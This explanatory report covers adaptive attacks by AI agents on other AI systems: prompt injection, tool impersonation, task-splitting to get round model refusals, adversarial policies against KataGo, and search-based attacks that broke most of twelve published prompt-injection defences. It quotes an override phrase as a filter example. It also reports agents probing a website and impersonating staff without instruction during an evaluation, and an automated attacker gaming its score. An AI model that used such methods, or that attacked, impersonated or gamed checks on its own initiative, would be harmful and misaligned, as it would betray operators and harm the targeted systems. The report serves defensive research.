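# Defending AI systems against adaptive attacks by other AI agents

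## What it means for one AI agent to attack another

An AI agent is a program built on an AI model that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal, usually with tools such as a web browser, an email account or a shell for running typed commands. For example, an agent asked to "find me a cheaper electricity contract" might search the web, compare tariffs, fill in a form and check the confirmation, whereas a chatbot that answers one question and stops is not an agent. An agent attacks another AI system when its actions lead that system to do or reveal something against the wishes of the people who run that system. The attacker may be following a criminal's orders or may end up attacking in the course of ordinary work. The target may be another agent, a game-playing program or a filter that screens messages.

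*A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman et al., 2025), a review of 274 papers, divides an agent's work into eight stages. The agent reads the request, retrieves stored information, reasons about it, plans, picks an action, carries it out, observes the result and reviews its own output, and then the cycle starts again. Simple agents skip some stages. Others repeat the middle stages many times on a single task, and many keep a memory between tasks.

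Because of this loop, an agent is a different target from a plain language model. A malicious input to a plain model produces a bad answer, and the damage mostly ends there unless a person acts on it. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba et al., 2026) traces how the same input travels through an agent: it alters the reasoning, the resulting decision changes the agent's memory or triggers a tool, the tool changes something outside the agent, and the agent later reads that change back. Suppose an agent that buys office supplies reads a web page that makes a false claim about the company's new preferred supplier. If the agent saves the claim to memory, it will send next month's order to the wrong firm, long after anyone would think to check the page.

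### Adaptive attacks and stealthy attacks

In *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, a survey of the threats that arise when agents interact, Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues (2025) point out that large automated attacks long predate AI agents. They see a shift from scripted attacks to goal-directed ones that can adapt as they proceed.

An adaptive attack is one that the attacker changes in response to the defence, by retraining, search or trial and error. For example, an adaptive program that sends fraudulent messages detects when they bounce, rewrites them and tries again, whereas a non-adaptive script mails the same message to a million addresses.

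A stealthy attack looks like normal activity to the observer. An attack can be stealthy without being adaptive, if its designer got the disguise right in advance, and an adaptive attack can be very easy to notice. Stealth also depends on what the observer examines, because automated sessions that could each pass for a customer's may stand out when viewed together. In a harmless case from September 2026, a consumer platform launched a personal AI agent, and the next day a new stream of automated traffic appeared on a telecom carrier's sites, presenting itself as an ordinary desktop browser. The visits signed in, reviewed bills and put devices in carts. When a new browser version came out, the carrier's customers took about two weeks to adopt it, while its use in this traffic went from almost none to around 98% in about 48 hours, according to Help Net Security's *Bots pose as AI agents, AI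 agents pose as humans* (2026), which draws on data from the security vendor Cequence.

No observer could detect the attacks at the far end of the scale, even with every message in view. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues give the example of hiding messages in ordinary text in a way that leaves no statistical trace.

### Three routes to the target

An attacker can manipulate the data a target reads without altering the target's software. In an experiment by Shearer and colleagues, described by Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, a trading agent that learned by trial and error to maximise its profit learned to manipulate a financial benchmark, which misled the other traders about the state of the market. Against agents built on language models, attackers usually use prompt injection. They hide instructions in data the agent reads, such as a web page, a document or a tool description, and the agent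 follows them as if its user had given them.

An agent can also attack without planting false data, by exploiting a flaw in how its target makes decisions. Lu and colleagues had a trained attacker play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both lose if both betray. Its opponent was a simple learning program that kept adjusting its play to raise its own score. The attacker rewarded cooperation until the learner cooperated consistently, then switched between extortion and betrayal. It scored higher than it would have through steady mutual cooperation, and it didn't need access to the learner's code or learning rule.

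Impersonation exploits the target's trust in some other system. The Model Context Protocol, a standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced for connecting AI systems to outside tools, gives an agent the name and description of each available tool. An attacker can publish a malicious tool whose name and description closely resemble those of a legitimate one, worded so that the agent is likely to select it. Attackers can also impersonate agents. Over one week in October 2026, an online marketplace received 414,210 visits from traffic that carried the name of a widely used consumer AI agent. The traffic came from someone trying stolen passwords in bulk. All of it targeted the sign-in page, and every attempt failed.

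One attack can combine these routes. An agent is probably more likely to follow an instruction hidden in an email if the email also seems to come from the IT department.

### Where a hostile agent comes from

In the simplest case, an attack starts with a person who directs the agent. In October 2026 the startup Cathedral claimed that its AI agents had found paths to sensitive information at Anthropic in less than 12 hours, through vulnerabilities in third-party business software. *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026) reported that Anthropic confirmed access to a "limited set" of its sales, human resources and IT systems. Anthropic also said the researchers had earlier spent several days trying to breach its own software directly and failed. The target was ordinary business software rather than an AI agent, but the attack was adaptive because the approach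 changed after a failure, whether people or agents chose the new approach.

An outsider can also hijack someone else's agent. Lee and Tiwari demonstrated a text-only attack in which a hijacked agent automatically forwards the malicious instructions to the agents it works with. A hijacked agent is useful to an attacker because it already has its owner's passwords, tools and trusted status with other systems.

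Agents can also attack in pursuit of their task without anyone asking them to. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events in October 2026 in which agents probed the research organisation's site and impersonated its staff during an evaluation by another company, Trajectory Labs. The agents reached no private data. In a larger case, Fortune (2026) reported that more than 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills.

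The term "unprompted" needs some care. In the Epoch AI case, Trajectory Labs stated that nobody told the agents to hack or to impersonate anyone, according to a second-hand Russian-language account, andreyex.ru's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*. The same account reports that the agents had an impossible task and repeated orders never to stop. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues have a category for this, a hybrid in which people set the goal and the agent picks the means. They place it between goals that people set explicitly and behaviour that emerges from training.

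The damage can look identical in all of these cases, but the remedy differs. Access controls will stop some people from misusing an agent, but they won't stop an agent that attacks without being told to. To address that, developers have to change what training rewards, monitor what the agent does, or limit what they delegate to it.

It is hard to say how often agents attack other agents, as opposed to websites and company networks. Dave Gerry, chief executive of the security firm Bugcrowd, predicts in Axios' *Your agents can be hacked by other agents* that hacked agents will become the most common way into organisations. But according to the same article, many of the recent cases at AI laboratories involved agents acting in unintended ways, not hacking each other. Most of the evidence in the studies that Baek and colleagues selected comes from single agents, with less on complex groups, though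 they note that this describes their selection and not the whole field.

### How security teams usually work

Most organisations use several layers of defence. Software compares everything that arrives against a list of signatures, which are stored descriptions of known attacks, such as the fingerprint of a malicious file. Thresholds turn a count or a score into a decision, for example when there are more than five failed logins in a minute or a bot score is above 80. Filters block messages that contain certain words or that a classifier (a model trained to sort inputs into categories) rates as dangerous. Permissions fix what each account may open, change or send. When a detector raises an alert, a human analyst decides whether it matters and what to do. Shahriar and colleagues take the standard order of this work from a guide by the US standards institute NIST: detection, triage (sorting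 the urgent from the rest), remediation and response.

Analysts' time is usually the scarce resource. If a company logs a million normal events a day and its detector wrongly flags one in a thousand as attacks, reviewing the 1,000 false positives at five minutes each would take 83 hours of work every day. If the detector also catches ten real attacks that day, only about 1% of its alerts are genuine. Analysts in that position start to skim the alerts. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues cite alert fatigue and excessive trust in automated recommendations as common problems in security operations centres, and warn that an attacker could deliberately flood the staff with misleading information.

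Speed makes this worse. Shahriar and colleagues found that the offensive agents in their survey act more autonomously than the defensive ones, which often have to wait for a person's approval. The wait is reasonable because a defensive agent that wrongly shuts down a payment system does real harm, but attackers have no such constraint.

### Detection rules and permission rules

These layers contain two kinds of rule. A detection rule is a fixed test for what an attack looks like, such as a signature, a keyword filter or a threshold on suspicious behaviour. A permission rule is a fixed limit on what an agent may do, whatever its intent, such as a list of addresses it may contact.

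An agent that pays a company's invoices could be protected by a detection rule or a permission rule. A detection rule might block any email containing the phrase "ignore your previous instructions", but an attacker can get past it by rewording the sentence. A permission rule might let the agent pay only the 40 accounts on a list, up to £2,000 a time. Even if the attacker convinces the agent completely, a payment to any other account fails, provided that the software enforcing the list works and the agent cannot edit the list. The attacker could still provoke a wrong payment to a listed supplier, so the permission rule does not prevent all harm, but it limits the harm even if nobody recognises the attack.

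Detection rules and permission rules can look alike. "Raise an alert when payments look unusually frequent" is a detection rule because it depends on a judgement about what is normal. "Allow no more than ten payments a day" is a permission rule, even though it also counts payments.

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues describe a shift in ordinary computer security from anti-malware software, which cleans up after the fact, to systems that refuse everything by default and grant each program the minimum access its task requires. They want the same for agents. They argue that some attacks may be indistinguishable from normal behaviour on the available evidence, so the environment itself has to bound the worst case by limiting permissions, resources and communication. They are proposing a research programme more than reporting a finding, and they leave the formal treatment to later work. But the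 practical part of the argument holds even if no attack is perfectly undetectable, as long as the detectors in use will miss some attacks.

Permission rules have their own weaknesses. Permitted actions can add up to a forbidden one. For example, an agent may have good reason to read a customer file and good reason to send a message, but the two together can leak the file. Judging whole sequences of actions in context remains an open research problem, according to Schroeder de Witt and colleagues. They also say that most current deployments give an agent the login of a person or an existing service. The agent can then do everything that login allows, and the logs may not show whether the person or the agent acted. Limits also make an agent less useful. An agent that can pay only 40 accounts cannot pay a new supplier until somebody adds that supplier's account.

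### What an attacker gains by probing

A fixed detection rule is weak against an attacker who can test it, because each test reveals something about the rule. Suppose a website blocks any visitor who makes more than some secret number of requests per minute, somewhere between 1 and 1,000. The attacker tries 500. If the site blocks that, the limit is lower, so the attacker tries 250 next. Otherwise, the attacker tries 750. Each try halves the remaining range, so ten tries are enough to find the exact limit, since 2 to the power of 10 is 1,024. The attacker then stays just below it. Real detectors combine many signals and take longer to work out, but the same principle applies as long as the rule doesn't change and the attacker can tell whether an attempt was blocked.

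An attacker with black-box access can send inputs to a model and observe its outputs, but cannot see its internals. Shahriar and colleagues found that most of the attacks in their survey succeed with only this access.

Probing a permission rule helps an attacker less. An attacker who discovers that the invoice agent cannot pay account 41 still cannot make it do so. The attacker then has to find a bug in the enforcement or a harmful use of the permitted accounts.

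At one consumer brand, behavioural analysis of sessions blocked 3.51 million unauthorised login attempts in 31 days, and about 82% of that traffic had scored too low to trigger conventional bot detection, according to Help Net Security. The figures come from Cequence, which recommends monitoring behaviour, so they are better read as an example than as a typical rate. They also don't include attempts that the behavioural analysis missed. Behavioural analysis is itself a detection rule, and an attacker who learned how it worked could start to vary the behaviour.

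Published test scores tend to hide this weakness. A test on a fixed set of attacks measures the share that get past a detector, but an attacker looks for the most harmful input that will get past it. A detector that stops 990 of 1,000 test attacks scores 99%, whether the ten that got through were all harmless or one of them would have emptied a bank account. The most harmful input that would get through may not even be in the test set. Baek and colleagues list limited testing of defences against adaptive attacks among the gaps in the evidence they reviewed.

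An attacker can also split up a harmful task so that no model refuses its part. Jones and colleagues, whose work Schroeder de Witt and colleagues summarise, paired Claude 3 Opus, a capable model with strict safeguards, with a weaker, jailbroken Llama 2 model. A jailbreak is input that gets a model to do what it was trained to refuse. Each model alone succeeded in producing vulnerable code less than 3% of the time. The pair succeeded 43% of the time when the capable model handled the difficult parts that looked harmless and the weaker model handled the rest.

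Detectors that an attacker can always evade may still be useful, because evading them may force the attacker into a weaker attack. Spoofing in financial markets, for example, means placing orders that one intends to cancel, to fake supply or demand. Wang and Wellman found that a spoofing strategy could adapt to evade a series of progressively better detectors, but that it moved prices less effectively as it did so. The loss of effectiveness has to be measured case by case, and Schroeder de Witt and colleagues caution that more sophisticated spoofing might not lose as much.

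### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Even an attacker who learns nothing gains from persistence. Researchers often report an attack success rate, and here it means the share of attempts that work. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that all n of them fail is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success (p = 0.01), the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. With 300 attempts, it is about 95%. If a better defence lets through only one attempt in a thousand, the attacker needs ten times as many attempts to reach the same odds, or 1,000 for 63% and 3,000 for 95%. That many attempts would take a person about a week, but a program may make them in minutes at modest computing cost.

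The assumption that attempts are independent is often a poor one. If a deterministic rule blocks a message once, it will block the same message all 300 times. Targets also differ in how vulnerable they are. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success against half of the targets and no chance against the rest, the average success rate is still 1%, but 300 attempts on a randomly chosen target have only about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once. Further attempts add almost nothing to that chance.

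An attacker that learns is likely to succeed sooner than the formula predicts. If its chance of success on each attempt starts at 1% and rises by only 0.1 percentage points after every failure, its chance of succeeding at least once passes 63% after 36 attempts instead of 100.

Lockouts lower the attacker's chance of success. If every failed attempt carries a 5% risk that the defender permanently closes the account, the attacker's overall chance levels off at about 17% per account, however many attempts it planned. An attacker who can open ten accounts under the same conditions brings its overall chance back up to about 84%, so the protection depends on how hard it is to open a new account.

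## Go programs beaten by an AI trained to exploit them

The cleanest measurements of one AI attacking another come from the board game Go. Between 2022 and 2024, researchers trained an AI to beat KataGo, the strongest Go program publicly available when they began. KataGo's developer patched the program, and the researchers trained their attacker again. The attacker was never locked out and could play as many games as the researchers could pay for.

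In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. Players may also pass. Two passes in a row end the game, and whoever controls more of the board wins.

KataGo's neural network has two main outputs: a set of promising moves and an estimate of the chance of winning. Before each move, the program uses both to decide which possible continuations to search. Researchers measure this search in visits, roughly the number of positions examined per move. KataGo learned by self-play, playing tens of millions of games against itself and adjusting its network to match what the search found and who won. With no search it plays like a weak professional, and with more than 128 visits it is stronger than any human.

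A Go program trained by self-play only learns about the positions that its own style of play leads to, so it can have weaknesses even though each version has to beat an equally strong opponent. The proof that self-play converges to a strategy no opponent can exploit applies to an idealised form of self-play.

### Training against a frozen opponent

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues tried to find what self-play had missed. They froze a KataGo network so that it could not learn from its losses, then trained a much smaller network to beat it. The attacker started with random weights, learned only from its own moves, and was rewarded for winning. It also searched before each move, using KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. This requires the network's output for any position but not its internal weights, and anyone who runs a copy of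 KataGo can get those outputs.

A network with random initial weights loses every game to KataGo and so struggles to learn anything. The attacker therefore started against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved to a stronger one whenever it was winning more than half its games. Once it reached the final version, the researchers raised KataGo's search budget in steps.

The result is an adversarial policy, a strategy that wins by making a particular opponent play badly. Earlier researchers had found adversarial policies against simulated humanoid robots. Those robots performed below human level, so a lack of skill could have explained their losses, but it can't explain KataGo's.

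In the first, crude exploit, the attacker got KataGo to pass while KataGo was behind on points, then passed as well to end the game and win. Training the attacker took about 20 GPU-days (one GPU-day is one graphics chip, here an Nvidia V100, running for a day), or 0.13% of KataGo's training compute. The attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result, and the attacker lost all 1,000 test games.

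That ban is a permission rule. It kept the next attacker from winning any games through an early pass, but that attacker won in another way. The ban also created a new weakness. In some positions, whichever player moves first loses stones, so the right move is to pass, but KataGo no longer could. A separate training run produced an attacker that repeatedly set up such positions.

The next attacker, trained against KataGo with the ban in place, also beat KataGo without it:

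| KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

Given the number of games, the bottom two rates could easily be ten points too high or too low. More search clearly helps KataGo, but at 10 million visits a single move takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware. Wang and colleagues also gave KataGo 1 billion visits to find a better move in each of five positions from games it had lost at 1 million visits, and it chose a losing move in all five.

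Training this attacker took 2,223 GPU-days, about 14% of the researchers' estimate of KataGo's training compute. An earlier version, trained with 7.6% of that estimate, already won 94% of its games at 4,096 visits. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) later used a higher estimate of KataGo's training compute, which lowers the 14% to 10%.

### The ring that KataGo misreads

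The attacker begins by placing a small group of stones and letting KataGo surround it. KataGo's surrounding stones form a ring, which the researchers call a cyclic group. The attacker then surrounds the ring from outside and closes in until it can capture the whole ring at once, which removes enough stones to decide the game.

KataGo could easily defend itself by capturing the small group inside the ring before the ring is captured, as an amateur would. But for most of the game, KataGo's network typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the ring is captured.

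Nobody has fully explained the mistake. When Wang and colleagues changed one stone to break the ring, the network's activity changed sharply in a few channels of one deep layer. Training KataGo to resist the attack changed the same channels in a similar way. These results locate the problem in the network but don't show what the network computes there. KataGo's developer, David Wu, suggested that the network judges whether a group is safe by a local calculation that fails on larger groups.

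The attacker is a bad Go player. A novice on the research team beat it, and it ranked at about novice level after playing over 2,300 games in a month on a public Go server. It trained only against KataGo, so it was never rewarded for ordinary skill. While it sets the trap, it falls far behind on the rest of the board, so it loses badly if the opponent notices the ring. The attacker beats KataGo and KataGo beats professionals, but amateurs beat the attacker.

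People can use the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, an expert player on the team, learned it from the attacker's game records and then played without computer help. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo bot run by people outside the team, the strongest bot available on the server at the time, and won again after giving the bot nine free stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would beat practically anyone. Other players have since used ring attacks against several other top programs.

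The trained attacker won less often against Go programs other than KataGo. Without further training, it won 6.1% of 132 games against Leela Zero and 3.5% of 142 against ELF OpenGo. Even these rates are striking, because the best human players almost never beat either program. The attacker did worse because it was still predicting KataGo's replies and the other programs often replied differently, whereas Pelrine, a human player, could adjust to their moves.

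### Three defences

In December 2022, Wu began patching KataGo by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which a ring attack was already under way. By May 2023 the original attacker won none of 50 games, even when KataGo used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues trained the attacker for another 1,155 GPU-days, after which it won 47% of games against the patched network at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

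Tseng and colleagues then tested three defences with the same attack method. The first was longer training on ring positions, which later KataGo networks had received. The second was nine rounds of training in which they trained KataGo to beat the latest attacker, then retrained the attacker to beat the new KataGo. They didn't train KataGo against the ninth attacker, so they could use it to test the finished network. The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. If Wu's explanation was right, the transformer might not have the weakness.

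The table gives the attackers' win rates. For the transformer, which was not trained against attacks, the "known attack" is the original attacker playing against a network using 512 visits.

| Defended network | Known attack | Retrained attacker, 4,096 visits | Retrained attacker, 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 0% | 65% | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 3% | 75% | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | low single digits | 59% | 42% |
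| Vision transformer | 2.5% | – | 78% |

The two KataGo rows are successive rounds of the same contest. In February 2024 Wu added positions from the attacker that had beaten the December network to KataGo's training, and by May that attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits had dropped from 65% to 3%. The researchers then retrained an older attacker, which found a bigger, oblong ring.

The extra patching did not visibly increase the compute needed for an attack. Retraining the attacker to beat the May network took 293 GPU-days, compared with 1,098 for the December network, and both runs started from the same older attacker. Tseng and colleagues suspect that something about the December run itself, such as a drawn-out training schedule, made it slow, so the figures don't show that KataGo became easier to attack.

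The December network also had a weakness unrelated to rings. A "gift" attacker led it to give up two stones to take one back, but the recapture was illegal because Go forbids moves that repeat an earlier board position. KataGo made this mistake even though the network's input marks moves that are illegal for this reason. The attacker won 91% of games when KataGo used 512 visits, but far fewer when KataGo searched more.

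In the nine-round experiment, training KataGo to beat each attacker took 282 GPU-days in total, while training the attackers took 5,114, about 18 times as much. The defended network gained partial protection. Two new attackers, which had not trained against its intermediate versions, won 81% and 91% of games at 512 visits but only 4% and 5% at 4,096. The last attacker in the series, which had trained for longer, did far better at high visit counts.

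The transformer result is evidence that convolution is not the sole cause of the weakness. As the transformer got stronger during training, it also became more vulnerable to the original attacker. However, it had only 563 GPU-days of training and needed about 65,000 visits to reach an estimated superhuman level, and the attacker had used more total compute than the transformer. The 78% result therefore shows that the weakness survives a change of architecture, but not that exploiting it there takes little compute. Self-play is now a suspected cause, because a program trained that way meets only an opponent with the same blind spots. Tseng and colleagues don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would avoid the problem.

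### Blocking an attack and removing a weakness

KataGo misjudges ring-shaped groups. Each attacker found one way to exploit this, and each patch trained the network to defend against roughly that attack. The variants differ in the size of the ring, where it lies and what sits inside it. These differences hardly matter to a human player, who can almost certainly stop every ring attack after learning to stop one, but the networks did not generalise in this way.

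So a defence's record against known attacks is poor evidence that the weakness has been fixed. The May 2024 network won 97% of its games against the attacker from the previous round. With 293 GPU-days of retraining, it won 25%.

Retraining an attacker against the finished defence is a much better test, but only a successful attack is conclusive. It proves that the weakness remains and sets an upper limit on the compute needed to exploit it. A failed attack may only mean that the attacker needed more training. The original ring attacker made little progress for several hundred GPU-days and then improved abruptly, so anyone who had stopped the run early would have concluded that KataGo was safe.

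Patching might eventually remove the whole weakness if a defender could collect enough different attacks, since any fixed attack is easy to block. Wang and colleagues thought that much more training of this kind might make KataGo impractical to exploit. The bottleneck is the work needed to find the attacks. A later thesis, *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), presents MADRID, a method that searches, without training an attacker, for many different situations that an AI agent handles badly. If something like it worked in Go, each round of patching could cover far more attacks. Training KataGo against a varied population of opponents instead of a single copy of itself might also help.

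### How far the result carries

Several features of these experiments favoured the attacker. Go has exact rules and a clear winner, so the attacker could learn from every game whether its approach had worked. It needed only computing time to play about a million games, and it faced no penalty for losing. KataGo also stayed fixed within each training run, whereas a company under attack can close accounts, call the police or change its defences partway through. Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that update while an attacker is still learning, but didn't test them.

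These protections are less effective if the attacker can practise on a copy. An attacker could play its million games in private against open-source software and face the real target only once its method was finished. Pelrine did roughly this, and needed no practice against the bot itself. Even the poor transfer to Leela Zero would matter if one success were enough. At 6.1% a game, and assuming the games are independent, an attacker has about an even chance of winning at least once in 11 games. The attacker also doesn't have to consult the target's network during play. Three of the later attackers, playing without search, won between 13% and 29% of games against targets using 512 visits. They had trained against those same networks, though, so this result doesn't show how they would do against unfamiliar targets.

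Go also favours the defender in some ways. An attacker can only place a stone or pass, whereas an agent that reads email must handle anything a person can write. An email agent also becomes less useful if it refuses every odd request, a trade-off that Go programs don't face. Tseng and colleagues conclude that robustness will probably be harder to achieve in open-ended settings. That seems likely, but experiments on Go can't establish it, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. Other researchers have since run adaptive attacks on defences for language models, which provide more direct evidence.

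A Go program also can't limit the damage from a mistake. Once KataGo loses the ring, it loses the game, and no rule could have limited that loss while leaving it free to play. The operator of an invoice-paying agent can use permission rules to cap losses, even if the agent's judgement has a flaw as serious as KataGo's.

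## Twelve published defences tested against attackers that adapt

Defences for language models have much the same weakness as the patches to KataGo. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, and broke most of them more than 90% of the time. Their developers had mostly reported attack success rates near zero. The 14 researchers, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, presented the work at the USENIX Security conference in 2026.

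The results differ so much because the two groups tested differently. In a static evaluation, a developer tests a defence against a fixed collection of known attacks and counts how many succeed. In an adaptive evaluation, the attacker sees how the defence responds and keeps changing the attack. Static collections tend to make a defence look better than it is, because people wrote the attacks to beat older models and developers often train the defence on similar examples. Some developers also run automated attack programs from earlier research, but they rarely adjust them to the defence they are testing.

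Image recognition had the same problem a decade earlier. Researchers published many defences against adversarial examples, which are images with small changes that make a program misread them, and other researchers regularly broke those defences with variants of known attacks. For language models, *Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier result in which adaptive attacks succeeded 50% of the time against eight prompt-injection defences. Yet developers still test most defences on fixed, hand-written injections, according to *AutoDojo* (2026), which presents a benchmark that generates injections to suit each defence.

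### Four kinds of defence

Three of the 12 defences add text to the model's prompt. Spotlighting marks the untrusted data, for example with special delimiters, so the model can tell it apart from the user's instructions. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted data so the model doesn't lose track of the request. RPO, a defence against jailbreaks, uses an automated procedure to find text that makes the model refuse a set of known harmful requests.

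Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign instead train the model on examples of attacks, in the hope that it will resist new ones. Circuit Breakers deals with jailbreaks and the other two with prompt injection. MetaSecAlign had a reported attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo, a standard test. In AgentDojo, an agent does office tasks with tools such as email and a calendar, while an attacker plants instructions in the data it reads.

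PromptGuard, PIGuard, Protect AI's detector and Google's Model Armor are filters. Model Armor is proprietary, but the other three are small language models trained on harmless prompts and known attacks.

Data Sentinel and MELON rely on the attacker not knowing something. Data Sentinel gives a detector model a secret key and tells it to repeat the key while ignoring the text under inspection. If instructions in the text distract the model from repeating the key, the system flags the text. Its developers reported that it caught almost all attacks, including some designed to evade it. MELON runs the agent twice, once with the user's request and once with a harmless request to summarise the data. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the call probably came from the data rather than the user. The title of the MELON paper calls it a "provable defense".

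All 12 defences are designed either to recognise an attack or to get the model to ignore it. None limits what an agent can do once an attack has fooled it. Nasr and colleagues left out designs such as CaMeL, in which the agent settles its plan before it reads any untrusted data. They did so because, in most of the test scenarios, an injection can't change such a plan and so is bound to fail. These designs suit fewer tasks, however.

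### Propose, score, select, update

The attacks all repeat the same cycle. The attacker proposes some inputs, scores each by how close it came to succeeding, selects the best and updates its method before proposing more. With a score from 1 to 10, the attacker can keep a failed attempt that got a 4 and improve it, whereas a hundred attempts marked only as failures would give it little idea of what to try next.

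Nasr and colleagues ran this cycle in four ways. One of them, the gradient method, calculates how a small change to each part of the input would affect the model's output. It needs access to the model's internals, and it is unreliable on text because a word can't change by a tiny amount the way a pixel can. The researchers used it only on RPO.

The attacker in the reinforcement-learning method was a language model without safety training. For each sample, it had 32 sessions of five attempts. After each attempt it received the defended system's response and a score, and the training procedure then adjusted the attacker to favour whatever had scored well. Against Data Sentinel, its simple early proposals failed immediately, but it then found a few partial successes and quickly refined them, improving as abruptly as the Go attacker had.

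The search method keeps a pool of promising inputs. In each round, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reads some of them and their scores, then writes eight new variants. Another model grades the results. The search could make up to 800 attempts on each scenario.

The researchers also held an online competition with $20,000 in prizes, and more than 500 people took part. Participants typed in one injection at a time and watched the agent's reasoning and tool calls. The organisers disguised the models' names and didn't reveal whether a defence was running.

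Automated attackers sometimes learn to cheat the scoring. In the StruQ experiment, the attacker was meant to make the model print a particular phrase, but it found that repeating a string many times raised its score without really testing the defence. The researchers therefore checked the successful attacks by hand.

### What the attacks achieved

The table shows the search method's results on 80 AgentDojo scenarios. The attack success rate is the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt worked. The fixed attack is a template that comes with AgentDojo. The last column gives the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed on the full benchmark.

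| Defence | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, GPT-5 Mini | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
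| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |

The Protect AI row leaves out some scenarios that the detector made impossible, so its rates aren't strictly comparable with the others.

MetaSecAlign is a modified model, not an add-on, so it isn't in the table. The fixed attack succeeded against it in 5% of scenarios and the search in 96%. On other benchmarks, reinforcement learning succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and 100% of the time against Circuit Breakers and StruQ. The gradient method succeeded 96% of the time against RPO. An attacker facing Data Sentinel had to get past the detector and make the model do a different job from the one assigned, such as sorting spam instead of judging the mood of a text. The model did the attacker's job with over 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defence.

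The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence. A developer who used that attack to test any of these seven defences on that model would have measured a perfect score, but would have got the same score with no defence. The search still succeeded in 75% of scenarios against the undefended model.

GPT-5 Mini is also the main exception to the headline figure of 90%. Spotlighting didn't help Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it lowered the search's success rate on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%. Nasr and colleagues believe a larger budget would close the gap, which is plausible, but they didn't test it.

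Many of the successful injections read like routine office procedure. They present the attacker's task as something the agent has to finish before it can do what the user asked, so Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request, helps little. The reinforcement-learning attacker usually imitated the system's own instructions when attacking defences that rely on training. The attack on Data Sentinel redefined the assigned job instead of adding a new one. The search beat MELON in 76% of scenarios on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, without any information about how MELON works. When the researchers supplied a description of MELON, the search soon found injections that made the agent behave harmlessly if its task was to summarise, and the success rate rose to 95%.

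### How many attempts the attacks needed

Real attackers can't usually make unlimited attempts, but Nasr and colleagues deliberately disregard the resources an attack requires. They follow the convention in security research of testing a defence against an attacker who knows its design and has plenty of computing power. They accept that a defence can be secure because breaking it would take more computation than anyone has, as with good encryption, but they don't consider it secure if a cluster of GPUs can break it in a day.

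The search needed few attempts to succeed. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro with no defence, the median number of attempts to the first success was 13. Spotlighting raised it to 14 and PIGuard to 46. The highest median for any combination of defence and model was 110, for MELON on GPT-5 Mini. These medians leave out the scenarios where the search never succeeded, so they understate the difficulty a little. Most searches stopped making progress after 100 to 200 attempts.

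The feedback the search received is less realistic than the number of attempts it was allowed. When it attacked a filter, it received the filter's confidence score as well as its decision. Someone who hides instructions in a web page for a stranger's agent to find would normally see neither, and might never learn whether the agent had read the page. An attacker can partly get around this by practising on a copy, as people can with open-source Go programs. Protect AI's detector and PromptGuard are both free to download, but the attacker still has to guess which model and which filter the target uses.

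### People compared with automated search

People and the search method both attempted 29 of the scenarios. The people collectively succeeded on all 29, while the search succeeded on 69%. This comparison is unfair to the search, which had one run at each scenario, whereas up to several hundred people might have tried the same one. Three participants individually attempted all 29. The best succeeded on 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. So in 2025 the search was about as good as a strong individual competitor, but much worse than the competitors as a group.

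The defences look stronger when measured by the share of competition submissions that succeeded. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro with extended reasoning, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without MELON and 0.4% with it. People still found 69 working injections against MELON across all the models, because a small chance of success per attempt adds up over many attempts.

Other defences didn't consistently lower even this rate. With Spotlighting, 43.7% of submissions against Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded, compared with 28.8% without it. Participants differed in skill and chose how much effort to put into each challenge, so the higher rate doesn't show that Spotlighting helps attackers. But it makes it hard to argue that Spotlighting offers much protection.

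### False alarms and layers of filters

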